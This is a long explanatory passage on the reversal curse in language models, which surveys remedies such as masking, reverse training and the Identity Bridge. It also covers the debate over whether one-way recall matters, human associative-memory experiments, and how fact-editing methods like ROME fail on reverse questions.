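The three masked models had the same objective and could all use context from both sides, but their reverse scores ranged from 11.5% to 99.8%, so the objective can't be the whole explanation. The scores fall in the order the theory predicts. But relative encoding doesn't help without masking. Zhu and colleagues had found that next-token models fail at reversal both with relative encoding and with no positional encoding.

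The evidence from LLaDA is less direct. Jeon and colleagues finetuned it on forward facts about parents and children, and the probability of the correct reverse answer rose steadily but stayed below the forward probability. The attention scores for the two arrangements were positively correlated, and updates that helped with one direction tended to help with the other. These results fit the theory, but a network with many layers could show the same pattern for other reasons. For example, Coda-Forno and colleagues' measurements suggest that models trained by masking keep separate entries for the two directions.

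The theory also doesn't distinguish between reversible and one-way relations. "Alice likes Bob" would raise the score of Alice given Bob just as "Alice married Bob" would, which would make "Bob likes Alice" more likely too. Jeon and colleagues leave open how a model learns which relations are reversible. *The Factorization Curse* uses chains of three entities to show that a masked model can learn the difference, at least when its training includes examples of both kinds of question.

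### Reversal failures that remain in diffusion models

He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, report that masked diffusion models still have trouble with reversal. They trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", then on questions asking for A's parent. They also tested their remedy, DiffER, which changes the masking and the data.

| Question | Direction | Standard LLaDA | With DiffER |
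|---|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | Forward | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Whose child is A? | Forward, reworded | 24.5% | 28.1% |
| Who is B's child? | Reverse | 46.7% | 49.8% |
| Whose parent is B? | Reverse | 24.9% | 26.3% |

Accuracy drops sharply from the first question to the two reverse ones. But it drops just as sharply for "Whose child is A?", which, like the training questions, gives A and asks for B. Much of the loss must therefore come from the changed wording. The reverse scores may also be too high, because the pairs include real celebrities such as Johnny Depp and his daughter Lily-Rose, whom LLaDA's pretraining text probably mentions in both orders.

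The failure was much clearer for companies and their chief executives. Standard LLaDA was right 83.7% of the time when given a company and asked for its chief executive, but only 0.35% of the time when given the person and asked for the company. Dream, another diffusion model, also did far worse in reverse on the family facts, answering 21.3% correctly compared with 78.1% in the forward direction.

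The training procedure may be partly responsible. The first stage masked tokens anywhere in the statements, but it lasted three rounds. The second lasted 50 rounds and masked only the answers, so in that stage the model practised producing B from A and never A from B. A diffusion model can therefore also get one-sided practice, and this experiment doesn't show how it would do if both stages masked tokens anywhere in the text.

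DiffER always hides a name as a whole, because the standard model sometimes produced broken names such as "Charles Bhermerhorn" for Charles Schermerhorn. It also adds reversed statements and questions for 200 of the pairs, and exercises in naming the inverse relation for 200 pairs. Together, the changes raised accuracy on "Who is B's child?" by 3.1 percentage points. Hiding whole names, which teaches no reversed facts, alone raised it by 2.1 points. The rest of this small gain may come from teaching some answers directly, since the 200 pairs with reversed statements make up 13% of the facts.

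### Training on reversed text

One can also keep next-token prediction and change the text. Reverse training, the method of Golovneva and colleagues, uses every text twice, once as written and once with its parts in the opposite order. They compared four ways of dividing a text into parts. For the sentence "Tom Cruise was born to Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the results would look like this:

| Unit that stays intact | Reversed text |
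|---|---|
| Token or word | Pfeiffer Lee Mary to born was Cruise Tom |
| Name | Mary Lee Pfeiffer to born was Tom Cruise |
| Random segment | Lee Pfeiffer / born to Mary / Cruise was / Tom |

Tokens and words are separate options, but they look the same here if each word is one token. A marker separates the random segments, which change each time the text appears in training.

Reversing a sentence word by word puts "Pfeiffer" before "Cruise", as a reverse question does, but the model then learns to write "Cruise Tom". To answer normally, it has to start with "Tom", which it has only learned to produce after "Cruise". The researchers measured this problem using invented entities with names of two, three or five words. The training data stated all the facts forwards and half of them in reverse, and the test covered the other half.

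| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed by word | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Reversed with names intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversed in segments of up to 2 words | 100% | 98.4% | 22.7% |
| Reversed in segments of up to 3 words | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
| Reversed in segments of up to 5 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

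The method works reliably once the segments can be as long as the answer. Standard training failed completely, even though its data included half of the reverse facts as examples.

Results were similar for the invented celebrities. Reversing by token or word raised reverse accuracy by only two or three percentage points. When reversal kept names intact, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters recalled 89.7% of names from their descriptions but only 6% of descriptions from names, because the method had broken up the descriptions. Reversing the order of random segments of up to 25 tokens raised recall to 99% for names and 70% for descriptions, compared with 0% and 4% after standard finetuning.

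Reverse training teaches a model each fact in both directions rather than making it generalise from "A is B" to "B is A". For every tested fact, B comes before A in the reversed text, so the model is trained to produce A after seeing B. It only has to carry this over from scrambled word order to an ordinary question. Nobody has to identify the facts in the text or write reversed sentences for them.

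A model trained on reversed text also depends on the order of that text. Golovneva and colleagues tried the method on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, which begin with the person's name, so the reversed versions end with it, after all six attributes. Models trained on text reversed with names kept intact or in random segments recalled at least 97.8% of full names when given every attribute, but almost none when given only the birth date. The masked model in *The Factorization Curse* scored 68% on this kind of question, though with a tenth as many people. Random masking sometimes leaves the birth date visible and hides most of the rest, so a masked model gets some practice predicting the hidden text from little else.

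Golovneva and colleagues also pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text and asked them to name the celebrity children of given parents. Given ten attempts per question, models with standard training answered 3.9% correctly. Training on text reversed in random segments raised this to 6.6%, and reversing words while keeping some names intact raised it to 10.4%. The models were small and did about as badly in the forward direction, so the results show that reverse training helps with real text but not how well it would work in a leading model.

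### Reversed statements that a model writes itself

Lampinen and colleagues found that a model could reverse facts given in its prompt but not facts learned through finetuning. They therefore put the training documents in a model's prompt and had it generate statements that follow from them, including rephrasings and reversals. When they added these statements to the finetuning data, the finetuned model did much better on the reverse questions.

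The finetuned model has again trained on the reverse form of the tested facts, though this time a language model worked out the reversed sentences instead of a person adding them by hand. The remedy therefore does not show whether better training could make a network reverse facts without the reversed form first being written out.

### Reversal without any reversed facts

The Identity Bridge of Ma and colleagues is the only remedy here that neither states the tested fact in reverse nor has the model fill in A while B is visible. It also keeps next-token prediction. For each invented couple, the successful version of the training data contains three kinds of question and answer:

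| Question | Answer | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob | 6 |
| The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice | 1 |
| The name of Bob is? | Bob | 1 |

The test question is "The wife of Bob is?". No training item that mentions Bob has Alice as its answer.

This might work because "Alice's husband" is in effect a person with two known properties, a name (Bob) and a wife (Alice). In the third question, Bob has the same name, and the model has to infer that he also has the same wife. Ma and colleagues compare this to learning that one man lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, then inferring that another man who lives in Japan speaks it too. They prove that, in their simplified transformer, this kind of inference is the same optimisation problem as the reversal task with identity sentences.

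The 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 50%, far above the 1% expected from guessing among 100 names. This result refutes the claim that an autoregressive model can reverse a fact only if its training includes the reverse direction. Half of the answers were still wrong, partly because the model can use a shortcut. In "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", the answer repeats the name in the question, so the model can succeed by copying. Asked for Bob's wife, a model that copies will say "Bob". The models learned to copy within a few steps, largely stopped within 200 steps, and then slowly began to copy again.

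The result also depends on weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks the weights. Reverse accuracy was 12% with a weight decay of 0.15, 55% with 0.30 and 33% with 0.45. Some dependence is expected, because the theory relies on training to favour solutions with a small nuclear norm, which weight decay encourages. But the remedy is not yet general, because it works only within a narrow range of weight decay and does much worse on longer names.

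### What the remedies cost

Adding reversed sentences is the easiest remedy for someone who knows which facts matter. The Identity Bridge uses eight training items per couple, whereas one sentence saying that Bob's wife is Alice would teach the answer directly. It is mainly useful as evidence of what autoregressive models can do. For both approaches, and for the reversed data in DiffER, someone must identify the entities and their relation. He, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that doing this automatically for ordinary web text is difficult.

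Masking and reverse training don't need a list of facts. BICO left Llama's forward recall and its accuracy on ordinary maths problems intact, but it is only a finetuning method. Training by masking from the start is harder, because the model has to learn many more predictions from the same text. The masked models in *The Factorization Curse* were still improving after 1,500 training passes through WikiReversal.

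Golovneva and colleagues tested whether reverse training at pretraining scale hurts general performance. They trained one standard model on 2 trillion tokens of text and another on 1 trillion. The reverse-trained models used the same 1 trillion tokens twice, once in each direction. The table gives average scores on nine common benchmarks of reading, reasoning and knowledge.

| Training | Different text | Total processed | Average score |
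|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 trillion tokens | 2 trillion tokens | 49.4% |
| Standard | 1 trillion tokens | 1 trillion tokens | 47.5% |
| Reverse, random segments | 1 trillion tokens | 2 trillion tokens | 48.8% |
| Reverse, words with some names intact | 1 trillion tokens | 2 trillion tokens | 47.6% |

With the same amount of computing, models trained on reversed random segments scored 0.6 percentage points lower on the benchmarks than models trained on new text. With the same amount of text, they scored 1.3 points higher than models trained without reversal, but needed twice the computing. The version that did best on celebrities' parents gained almost nothing on the benchmarks. A developer with plenty of unused text would therefore do slightly better on ordinary tasks by training on more of it. If no unused text is left, reverse training could improve both ordinary tasks and the recall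 of facts in reverse.

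## The view that one-way recall is ordinary and mostly harmless

Whether any of these remedies is worthwhile depends on how much harm one-way recall does. Several commenters on Berglund and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong thought it did very little, and some also thought that people have the same limitation. These claims need separate evidence, because a limitation that people share with models could still do harm when people use a model as a reference work.

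### The case against calling it a defect

One commenter argued at length that one-way recall is harmless, and called this argument the "Approximator's Counter". A language model only approximates some ideal, such as a reasoner who obeys the laws of logic. If critics show that the model departs from the ideal but can't name anything useful it does worse as a result, then perhaps nobody needed the ideal. The commenter quoted Wittgenstein, who wrote that finding a contradiction in arithmetic would only prove that an arithmetic with a contradiction could still serve us very well. The commenter regarded Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down general knowledge as logical rules, as a failure even though it has no trouble with symmetry.

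For reversal, this argument gives two cases. If people at least occasionally write a reverse question and its answer, the training data will include them and the model can memorise them. If people never write them, the commenter argued, getting them wrong can't affect how well the model does its job. Hardly anyone is interested in Mary Lee Pfeiffer except as Tom Cruise's mother, so hardly anyone asks who her son is.

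The commenter also suggested that one-way storage might be an advantage. A network that reversed facts would have to learn which relations can be reversed, and the word "is" gives little indication. A white horse is a horse, for example, but a horse is not necessarily a white horse. The commenter checked ten of their own tweets containing "A is B" and found ten different meanings. Even when both orders are true, they can suggest different things to a reader, so a model that represented them identically would lose information about the text.

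That is a good reason not to merge two sentences, but a weaker reason to keep a fact accessible from only one side. A family tree shows that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother and not his daughter, and a reader can start from either name. A model could likewise store the relation once and learn separately how people tend to word it. In small tests, the loss of forward accuracy from learning both directions also seems tolerable. In the blank-infilling experiment, the smaller GLM model lost none and the larger one lost about nine points.

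### What the paper's authors replied

Berglund and colleagues accepted much of this. One of them agreed that the more people care about a fact, the more likely it is to appear in both orders, and that benchmarks written by people mostly test such facts. An author also argued that the curse could not be a serious obstacle to performance, because nobody had noticed it before. If overcoming it brought large gains, developers could have switched to masked models such as BERT.

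They disagreed mainly about facts that few people have written about yet. Someone using a model for new scientific work may need a result that is recent, underrated or misunderstood. The amount written about such a result is a poor measure of its importance.

The same author was less interested in reversal itself than in which conclusions a model can draw from its training data without writing out any reasoning. The group came across the reversal curse while studying this question. They had found that models could combine facts from two separate training documents to work out how to behave, which looks harder than reversing one fact. The author also gave the example of a model inferring that a coin is probably biased from the results of many flips scattered across different texts. On this view, reversal matters because it helps show the limits of such inferences.

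One author also found it interesting that two-way relations "don't seem to be worth learning". Someone replied that this assumed models fail to learn them *because* they aren't worth learning. Later experiments with masking and reversed text justified this caution by showing that networks can learn the reverse direction when the training objective requires it. The failure to learn it in ordinary training is therefore weak evidence that learning it would have taken too many resources or been of too little use.

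The commenter who set out the dilemma also considered a better objection to it, that reverse questions might be individually rare but common as a class, so failing all of them would limit how good a model could become. The commenter doubted this and predicted that fixing the reversal curse would bring no large gains on benchmarks that weren't designed to require reversal, except perhaps on trivia.

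In a later pretraining experiment by Golovneva and colleagues, reverse training did no better on common benchmarks than training on new text with the same amount of computing, which fits the prediction. But people write benchmarks about things they already consider important, so these averages are weak evidence about neglected facts. The commenter also conceded that the flaw might begin to matter once models could reliably answer the easier questions. Testing that would require comparing models of several sizes, trained with and without reversed data.

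### Do people learn in one direction too?

Berglund and colleagues assume in their introduction that a person who learns that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany can also say who the ninth chancellor was. They mostly leave the question of whether people suffer from some form of the curse for future work. In the discussion, one author guessed that people do learn in one direction, but called the guess highly speculative.

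The author's evidence was that we can't easily recite a poem backwards, whether by line, word or sound. We find counting down easier than saying the alphabet backwards because we practise counting down. In the author's account, we seem to reverse ordinary facts without effort because we go over them in both orders while memorising them. Someone learning Spanish, for example, repeats "casa, house, casa, house", so that each word follows the other. We forget most of what we read passively in newspapers, and the author guessed that the facts we remember mostly reached us in both orders.

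Others suggested how people recall things backwards. One thought that a person reciting a poem in reverse recalls a chunk forwards, holds it in working memory and rearranges it. Another commenter, alice wanderland, pointed out that we can't "hear" music backwards, and suspected that we can reverse the alphabet only by first translating it into something we can picture. GPT-4 similarly found the preceding verse of the Bible indirectly, by going through the verse numbers.

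In a related thread, a commenter gave their own memory as an example. They had just read that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother, so they could answer the question in either direction. They expected that in a month her name would mean nothing to them, and that they would need several repetitions to remember it. Comparing working memory to a model's prompt is fair, but the example would show one-way knowledge, rather than forgetting, only if the commenter could still name Cruise's mother after that month.

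*How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse* proposes testing people by asking one group who Tom Cruise's mother is and a second group who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, much as one asks a model the two questions in separate conversations. The commenter predicted, but did not show, that people would have the same gap as the models because they file the information under the celebrity rather than the parent. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, since people have heard Cruise's name far more often than his mother's, and a familiar name is easier to produce.

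### Experiments on word pairs

Psychologists have long studied a simpler version of the problem. In a paired-associate experiment, people study pairs of words, then see one word from a pair and try to recall the other. The test is forward if they see the first word and backward if they see the second.

Kahana, in *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (2002), reviewed two explanations of how people do this. In the independent association hypothesis, memory contains one link from A to B and another from B to A, and each can change without the other. In the associative symmetry hypothesis, A and B blend into a single new representation. Köhler proposed this in 1947, and Asch and Ebenholtz took it up in 1962. The choice between these hypotheses closely resembles the dispute about whether a language model has two entries for a fact or one shared record.

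The large majority of studies in the review found no difference between forward and backward recall, though some did. The finetuned GPT-3 models, by contrast, recalled almost nothing in reverse.

Equal scores don't tell us which hypothesis is right, however, since two separate links could happen to be equally strong. Kahana therefore proposed looking at whether people succeed on the *same* pairs in both directions. Suppose someone studies 100 pairs and recalls 60 in each direction. If each pair has a single record, and nothing else affects recall, the same 60 pairs should succeed both ways. If the two links are independent, we should expect the following:

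| | Backward recall succeeds | Backward recall fails |
|---|---|---|
| Forward recall succeeds | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 pairs | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 pairs |
| Forward recall fails | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 pairs | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 pairs |

Real results are much closer to what a single record would produce. Caplan (2006) describes experiments in which people took two tests on the same pair, first forward and later backward. Success on the two tests was correlated nearly as strongly as when both tests ran in the same direction.

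Separate links could also produce some of this agreement. Suppose the person paid close attention to half of the 100 pairs and recalls 90% of those in each direction, but only 30% of the rest. The average is still 60%, but the person now recalls 50 × 0.9² + 50 × 0.3² = 45 pairs both ways, even though the two links of each pair remain independent. A more direct test is to strengthen one direction and see whether the other improves too.

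*The effect of semantic relatedness on associative asymmetry in memory* reports two experiments of this kind. Participants studied a list that mixed 30 pairs of related words with 30 unrelated pairs, then took up to eight rounds of recall tests. For the related pairs, the forward and backward associations could be changed separately, which the researchers present as the first direct evidence for independent links. The Psychonomic Society, in *Why we don't serve "cheese and macaroni"*, explains that people can strengthen their memory for each direction of a related pair separately, and by different amounts.

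Human memory may therefore contain both kinds of storage. After studying a pair, people can usually recall either word from the other, even if later practice strengthens the two directions unequally. But next-token training on "A is B" does not give a model that initial ability to recall A from B.

### Lists, poems and the alphabet

Recall is symmetric for word pairs but not for longer sequences. In two experiments with groups of three words and longer lists, Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, found that people given one word recalled the word after it better than the word before it. In free recall, where people can report the words of a list in any order, they are about twice as likely to follow a word with the one that came after it in the list as with the one that came before it, and they do so faster.

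This supports the commenters' examples of the poem and the alphabet, which are long sequences. It also resembles GPT-4's results on *Pride and Prejudice*, though GPT-4 was about 80 times as successful forwards as backwards, while people in free recall favour the forward direction by about two to one. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but people's preference for one direction is much weaker than GPT-4's, which was almost unable to go backwards.

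A fact about a person is more like a pair than a list, since it connects one name with one description. *Cling together, swing together* includes a small test of such pairs, in which 130 people had to match the names Max and Ron with the adjectives "neat" and "calm". When given the name, 58% gave the right adjective for Max and 61% for Ron, compared with 55% who gave the right name for "neat" and 57% for "calm" when given the adjective.

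Only the scores that started from names were significantly above 50%, which the researchers took as chance. This could suggest a small reversal curse, though the gaps are only three and four percentage points. The 50% standard is also strict, because people could answer "do not know". Of those who chose a name for "calm", about 70% chose correctly, compared with about 76% when the same pair started from Ron. The test provides little evidence about unaided recall, because it used two pairs and gave people a choice of answers, but it showed no sign of anything like the models' failure.

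### Studied pairs and facts met in passing

A person in a paired-associate experiment knows that the two words belong together and that a test will follow. They can repeat the pair in both orders or form an image that includes both words. Autoregressive training on "A is B" gives a model no practice in recalling A from B.

The closest counterpart to human rehearsal is the method of Lampinen and colleagues, in which a model writes out reversed statements and then trains on them. The brain may instead learn more like a masked model. One commenter pointed out that we don't know how people learn, and that a brain could be predicting any part of a recent experience from any other part. In either case, people would remember pairs equally well in both directions because of how they learn, and models could do the same if they were trained differently.

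The word-pair experiments don't test facts that people meet in passing, which are a fairer match for a model's training text. An experimenter could test these by having people read stories that always put an invented person's name before their occupation, with no warning of a test, and later questioning separate groups in each direction. If people did far worse when given the occupation, the author's guess about newspapers would be much more plausible. Until then, the comparison between people and models holds for memorised sequences and for facts in front of them, which both reverse easily. It fails for deliberately learned pairs, where people's memory has been studied most and models do worst.

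### Why rare facts weaken the argument

The claim that one-way recall is harmless depends mostly on how often the training data state a fact in both orders. It is reasonable to assume that they do for a famous fact, but much less so for a rare one. In the earlier illustration, each mention of a fact has an independent 23% chance of using the less common order. A fact with nine mentions then has about a 90% chance of appearing in that order at least once, while a fact with two mentions has about a 41% chance.

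A single sentence in the other order may not be enough, either. One of the paper's authors reported that, in the group's experiments on combining facts from two documents, models succeeded only when training included ten or more paraphrases of each fact. That task is harder than memorising one answer, though, and the commenter expected that a single example would increasingly be enough for memorising.

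The dilemma also assumes that what people have written shows what they will ask, but people often consult a model because they couldn't find something written down in the form they needed. It also considers each fact separately, although failures add up across facts. One reverse question a year about each of 10,000 obscure facts can produce as many failures as 10,000 questions a year about one famous fact. The commenter was right to ask for evidence that such questions are common as a class, but a lack of benchmarks for them is not evidence that they are rare.

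Calderon and colleagues' finding that models recall a smaller share of the facts they encode when those facts come from little-visited pages supports the same conclusion, but it combines forward and reverse questions, so it doesn't show how much of the loss is due to direction. Models can also fail to recall facts about famous people. A reader told Berglund and colleagues that ChatGPT had denied that the physicist Ed Witten ever won a Fields Medal, the mathematics prize, but had included him when asked who won it in 1990. One anecdote can't separate the effect of direction from that of wording. Still, a user who asked only the first question would have been misinformed about a well-documented event.

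## What editing a fact inside a model reveals about its storage

To test whether a model stores a fact once for both directions, researchers edit the fact through the forward question and check whether the reverse answer also changes. In the first results, edits that nearly always changed the forward answer almost never changed the reverse one, which seemed to suggest that the model stores the fact separately for each direction. But the best-known editing methods change a part of the model used mainly for forward questions, so they could have missed a shared record.

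### How ROME chooses what to edit

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It starts with causal tracing, which runs the same prompt through the model three times. In the first run, the model is given "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which obscures the subject, so the model will probably get the answer wrong. The third run keeps the same noise but restores one vector, at one token and one layer, to its value from the first run. If the model then predicts "Seattle" again, the restored vector must carry information that the model uses to answer.

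indirect effect = P(Seattle | noise, one vector restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring only the layer-15 vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring a feed-forward layer's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention's contribution there recovered 1.6.

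Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject while the model processes the end of the subject's name. They also conjectured that any of these layers could hold any given fact. In every prompt, they gave the model the subject and had it predict the object, so they located the forward lookup but did not test for a reverse one.

### The weight update

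ROME treats the second weight matrix W of a feed-forward layer as a memory that turns a key k into a value Wk. Geva and colleagues had a similar key-value view, but each of their keys belonged to a single neuron, while a key in ROME is the whole pattern of neuron activations at one position.

Suppose we want a model to believe that Paris is the capital of England. ROME first runs the model on short random texts that end in "Paris" and averages the activations at the last token. This average is the key k\*. Next, it searches for an output vector v\* that makes the model complete "Paris is the capital of" with "England". A penalty discourages any change in what the model predicts after "Paris is a", so that Paris remains a city. Finally, ROME changes the weights:

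Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C describes which keys are common in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia, and including it reduces interference with other memories. The added matrix has rank one because it is the product of one column and one row. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

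The final fraction is the share of the edit that key k activates. It is 1 for the edited key and close to 0 for a key that has little in common with it.

The method works in the forward direction. In a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before the edit and 99.8% after.

### Why a reverse question misses the edit

A small example shows what happens when the question is asked in reverse. Let C be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let the key for Paris be (1, 0). The layer outputs two numbers, the first favouring "France" and the second "England". Before the edit, the key for Paris produces (4, 0). We want it to produce (0, 4), so the edit adds (−4, 4).

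The question "What is the capital of England?" does not mention Paris, so its key comes from other words. Let that key be (0.1, 0.995), which has the same length as the key for Paris but points in an almost perpendicular direction. The share of the edit it activates is

(1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.995) / (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 0.1

The output therefore changes by (−0.4, 0.4), a tenth of the full edit.

Even this tenth does not help, because it makes "England" more likely when the right answer is "Paris". The value v\* came from a search for a vector that produces the object, "England". To change the reverse answer, an editor would need a second key, taken from England, and a second value that favours Paris.

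### The BAKE benchmark

Researchers first tested edits by rewording the edited question and checking that unrelated facts stayed the same. Later benchmarks tested whether an edit also changes the model's answers about facts that depend on it, as Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) recount in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*. One of these benchmarks was RippleEdits, from Cohen and colleagues (2024). For example, if a model is edited to make Paris the capital of England, it should also change its answer about the language spoken in the country whose capital is Paris.

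*Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2023) added reverse questions to tests of edited models. In the paper's first version, GPT-J edited with ROME correctly answered 46.5% of questions that continued one step from the new object, 18.1% of longer chains, and 2.8% of reverse questions. The figures come from different datasets, but they suggest that an edit carries over more easily to further questions that start from the edited subject.

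Their benchmark, BAKE, sorts relations by how many answers each direction allows. "Is the capital of" is one-to-one. "Developed" is one-to-many, because Apple developed many products but the iPhone has one developer. Reverse questions for both types have a single answer, so BAKE includes open and yes-or-no versions of them. These two types account for 4,694 edits across 25 relations. The other 3,184 edits use relations such as "was written by", where a reverse question such as "What did Kafka write?" has several answers, so BAKE includes only yes-or-no versions.

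An open reverse question counts as correct if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would write neither. In the Paris example, "Paris" must be more probable than "London". The researchers kept only facts for which the unedited model gave the old answer a higher probability, so every reverse score starts at 0%.

The latest version of the paper, now called *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, compares nine methods. These are the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on the first part of the benchmark.

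| Method | How it makes the change | Forward | Reverse, open | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains one layer on the new fact | 97.9% | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| MEND | A second network computes the weight change | 90.8% | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| ROME | Adds one key and value | 99.4% | 0.3% | 41.1% |
| MEMIT | Spreads ROME's change over several layers | 99.7% | 0.2% | 29.9% |
| RECT | Limits the size of the weight changes | 98.4% | 1.0% | 37.4% |
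| AlphaEdit | Avoids directions that other facts use | 99.1% | 0.8% | 37.6% |
| GRACE | Stores edits in an added codebook | 98.1% | 2.5% | 41.9% |
| WISE | Stores edits in an added memory | 99.7% | 3.1% | 43.9% |
| IKE | Puts the new fact in the prompt | 96.3% | 45.8% | 76.5% |

Jacques Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome*, notes that MEMIT's extra layers make thousands of edits possible, while ROME could handle only about ten before the model's performance degraded. The extra layers made no difference on open reverse questions.

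Newer models did not help much either. With Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), ROME scored 98.7% forward and 0.2% in reverse, and AlphaEdit scored 98.5% and 0.9%. Putting the new fact in the prompt raised the reverse score to 51.8%.

That is still far below the near-perfect scores of the GPT-3 models that reversed invented facts in their prompts, probably because BAKE's facts are false. A model told that Paris is the capital of England has to set aside what its weights contain about London, whereas nothing in GPT-3's weights contradicted the facts about invented celebrities. Editing through the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't show how they store a fact.

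### Yes-or-no questions and BIRD

Most of the methods that change weights score much higher on yes-or-no questions than on open ones. A question such as "Is Paris the capital of England?" includes the edited subject, so the model can use the forward edit to check the statement. The same kind of forward check could explain why models recognise answers they can't recall. But the higher scores don't prove that the models checked anything, because an edit that made "yes" more likely in general would also raise them.

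In the first version of the paper, Ma, Gu and colleagues tried to repair the reverse direction with a method called BIRD. It assumes that the vectors for a fact roughly add up:

vector(object) ≈ vector(subject) + vector(relation)

BIRD extends ROME's search for v\* by pulling the subject plus the forward relation towards the new object, and the new object plus the inverse relation towards the subject. It also pushes the subject and the old object apart.

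The gains were small. For Llama 2, the score on yes-or-no questions rose from 40.8% with ROME to 42.7% with BIRD, and the score on open questions rose from 0.26% to 0.28%. This is probably because BIRD changes the value but still stores it under the subject's key, which a question that does not name the subject activates only weakly. The latest version of the paper no longer presents BIRD.

### What a failed reverse edit shows

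The near-zero scores show that these edits work in only one direction. It is harder to tell whether the original fact also had separate forward and reverse entries. The table shows what a model should answer after the Paris edit under three accounts of how it stores facts.

| Question after the edit | One shared record, rewritten | Two entries, forward one rewritten | One shared record, overridden only on the forward path |
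|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is Paris the capital of? | England | England | England |
| What is the capital of England? | Paris, unless London still wins | London | London |
| What is the capital of France? | No longer Paris | Paris | Paris |

BAKE uses the first two questions. A model that answers "London" to the second is using a different, unedited fact, that London is the capital of England. Even if the edit had rewritten a shared record about Paris, London might still be the more probable answer.

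The probabilities are more informative than the scores. If the edit had rewritten a shared record, "Paris" should have become more likely as an answer about England, even if it didn't overtake "London". Ma, Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 2 the average probability of the new answer stayed the same or fell.

They also found that a method can raise the reverse score without teaching the model anything. KN, a method in the first version that changes individual neurons associated with a fact, scored 41% on GPT-J's open reverse questions but only 39% on the forward ones. In Llama 2, it made both the old and the new reverse answers less likely. This narrowed the gap between them and could put the new answer ahead in some cases.

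The third question, which is not among BAKE's reverse questions, would be a better test of whether there are two entries. If an edited model outputs both that Paris is the capital of England and that the capital of France is Paris, the edit has removed the old fact in the forward direction but not in reverse. A single rewritten record could not produce both answers.

Even that result would not settle the last column of the table. An edit might leave the original record intact and add something that overrides it whenever the prompt mentions Paris. The reverse question would then still retrieve the old fact from the shared record. To rule this out, researchers would need to confirm that the edit changed the record itself.

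### Why locating a fact does not show where to edit it

Causal tracing finds the layers that matter for recalling a fact, but Hase and colleagues found that these are not necessarily the places where edits work best. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites their result as a reason to try ROME on several parts of Mamba, a language model with a different design from the transformer, instead of relying on tracing to choose one.

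The mismatch makes sense because tracing finds a vector that carries enough of the original fact to restore the answer, while an edit only has to add new information where it can reach the output. Each layer adds to the vector it receives from the layer before, so a strong enough addition at the subject's position could change the answer even if it is made in a layer that contributed little to the original recall.

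A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited weights held the fact, and the edit may instead have overridden a fact stored elsewhere. If the edited weights never held the original fact, a failed reverse edit is also weak evidence about how many entries that fact had.

An edit that does spread to the reverse question is more informative. If the editor targets only the forward answer and the reverse answer changes to match, the two answers must depend on something in common.

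### Models in which an edit reaches the reverse fact

In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found such edits in small transformers trained from scratch on invented families. They created 1,000 families of ten people, with 36 facts per family about husbands, wives, parents, children and siblings. For half the families, the training text left out all facts about fathers and mothers. The models could still work these out, since if Emily's husband is Julian and Julian's son is Mark, then Mark's father is Julian.

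The researchers trained 27 models with 12 layers and about 206 million parameters each, varying the weight decay. All of them learned the training facts perfectly. Those with a weight decay below 1.0 did poorly on the missing parents. At higher settings, some models still failed, but others answered almost every question correctly.

Kim and colleagues then tested three ways in which the models might represent a relation: as a linear transformation of the subject's vector, as a fixed shift from subject to object, or as a *bilinear* relation. In the bilinear form, a matrix M for each relation gives every pair of people a score:

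score(s, o) = sᵀ M o

Here s and o are the vectors for the subject and the object. Suppose Emily's vector is (1, 0), Julian's is (0, 1), and the matrix for "husband" has a 1 in its first row and second column and zeros elsewhere. The score for Julian as Emily's husband is 1, and the score for Emily as Julian's husband is 0. Swapping the matrix's rows and columns gives its transpose, Mᵀ, which works as the matrix for "wife":

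oᵀ Mᵀ s = sᵀ M o = 1

A single matrix can thus store both a relation and its inverse. The model in the earlier four-token example could read its table of scores only along the rows, but a model with a bilinear structure has learned to use the transpose as well.

In a model that had overcome the reversal curse, the bilinear probe identified the right person more than 95% of the time in the middle layers, compared with 33% for a probe given only the family and the relation. The other two probes stayed near or below 33%. Transposing the matrix for "husband" gave a good matrix for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave one for "father". None of this worked in a model that had failed to generalise.

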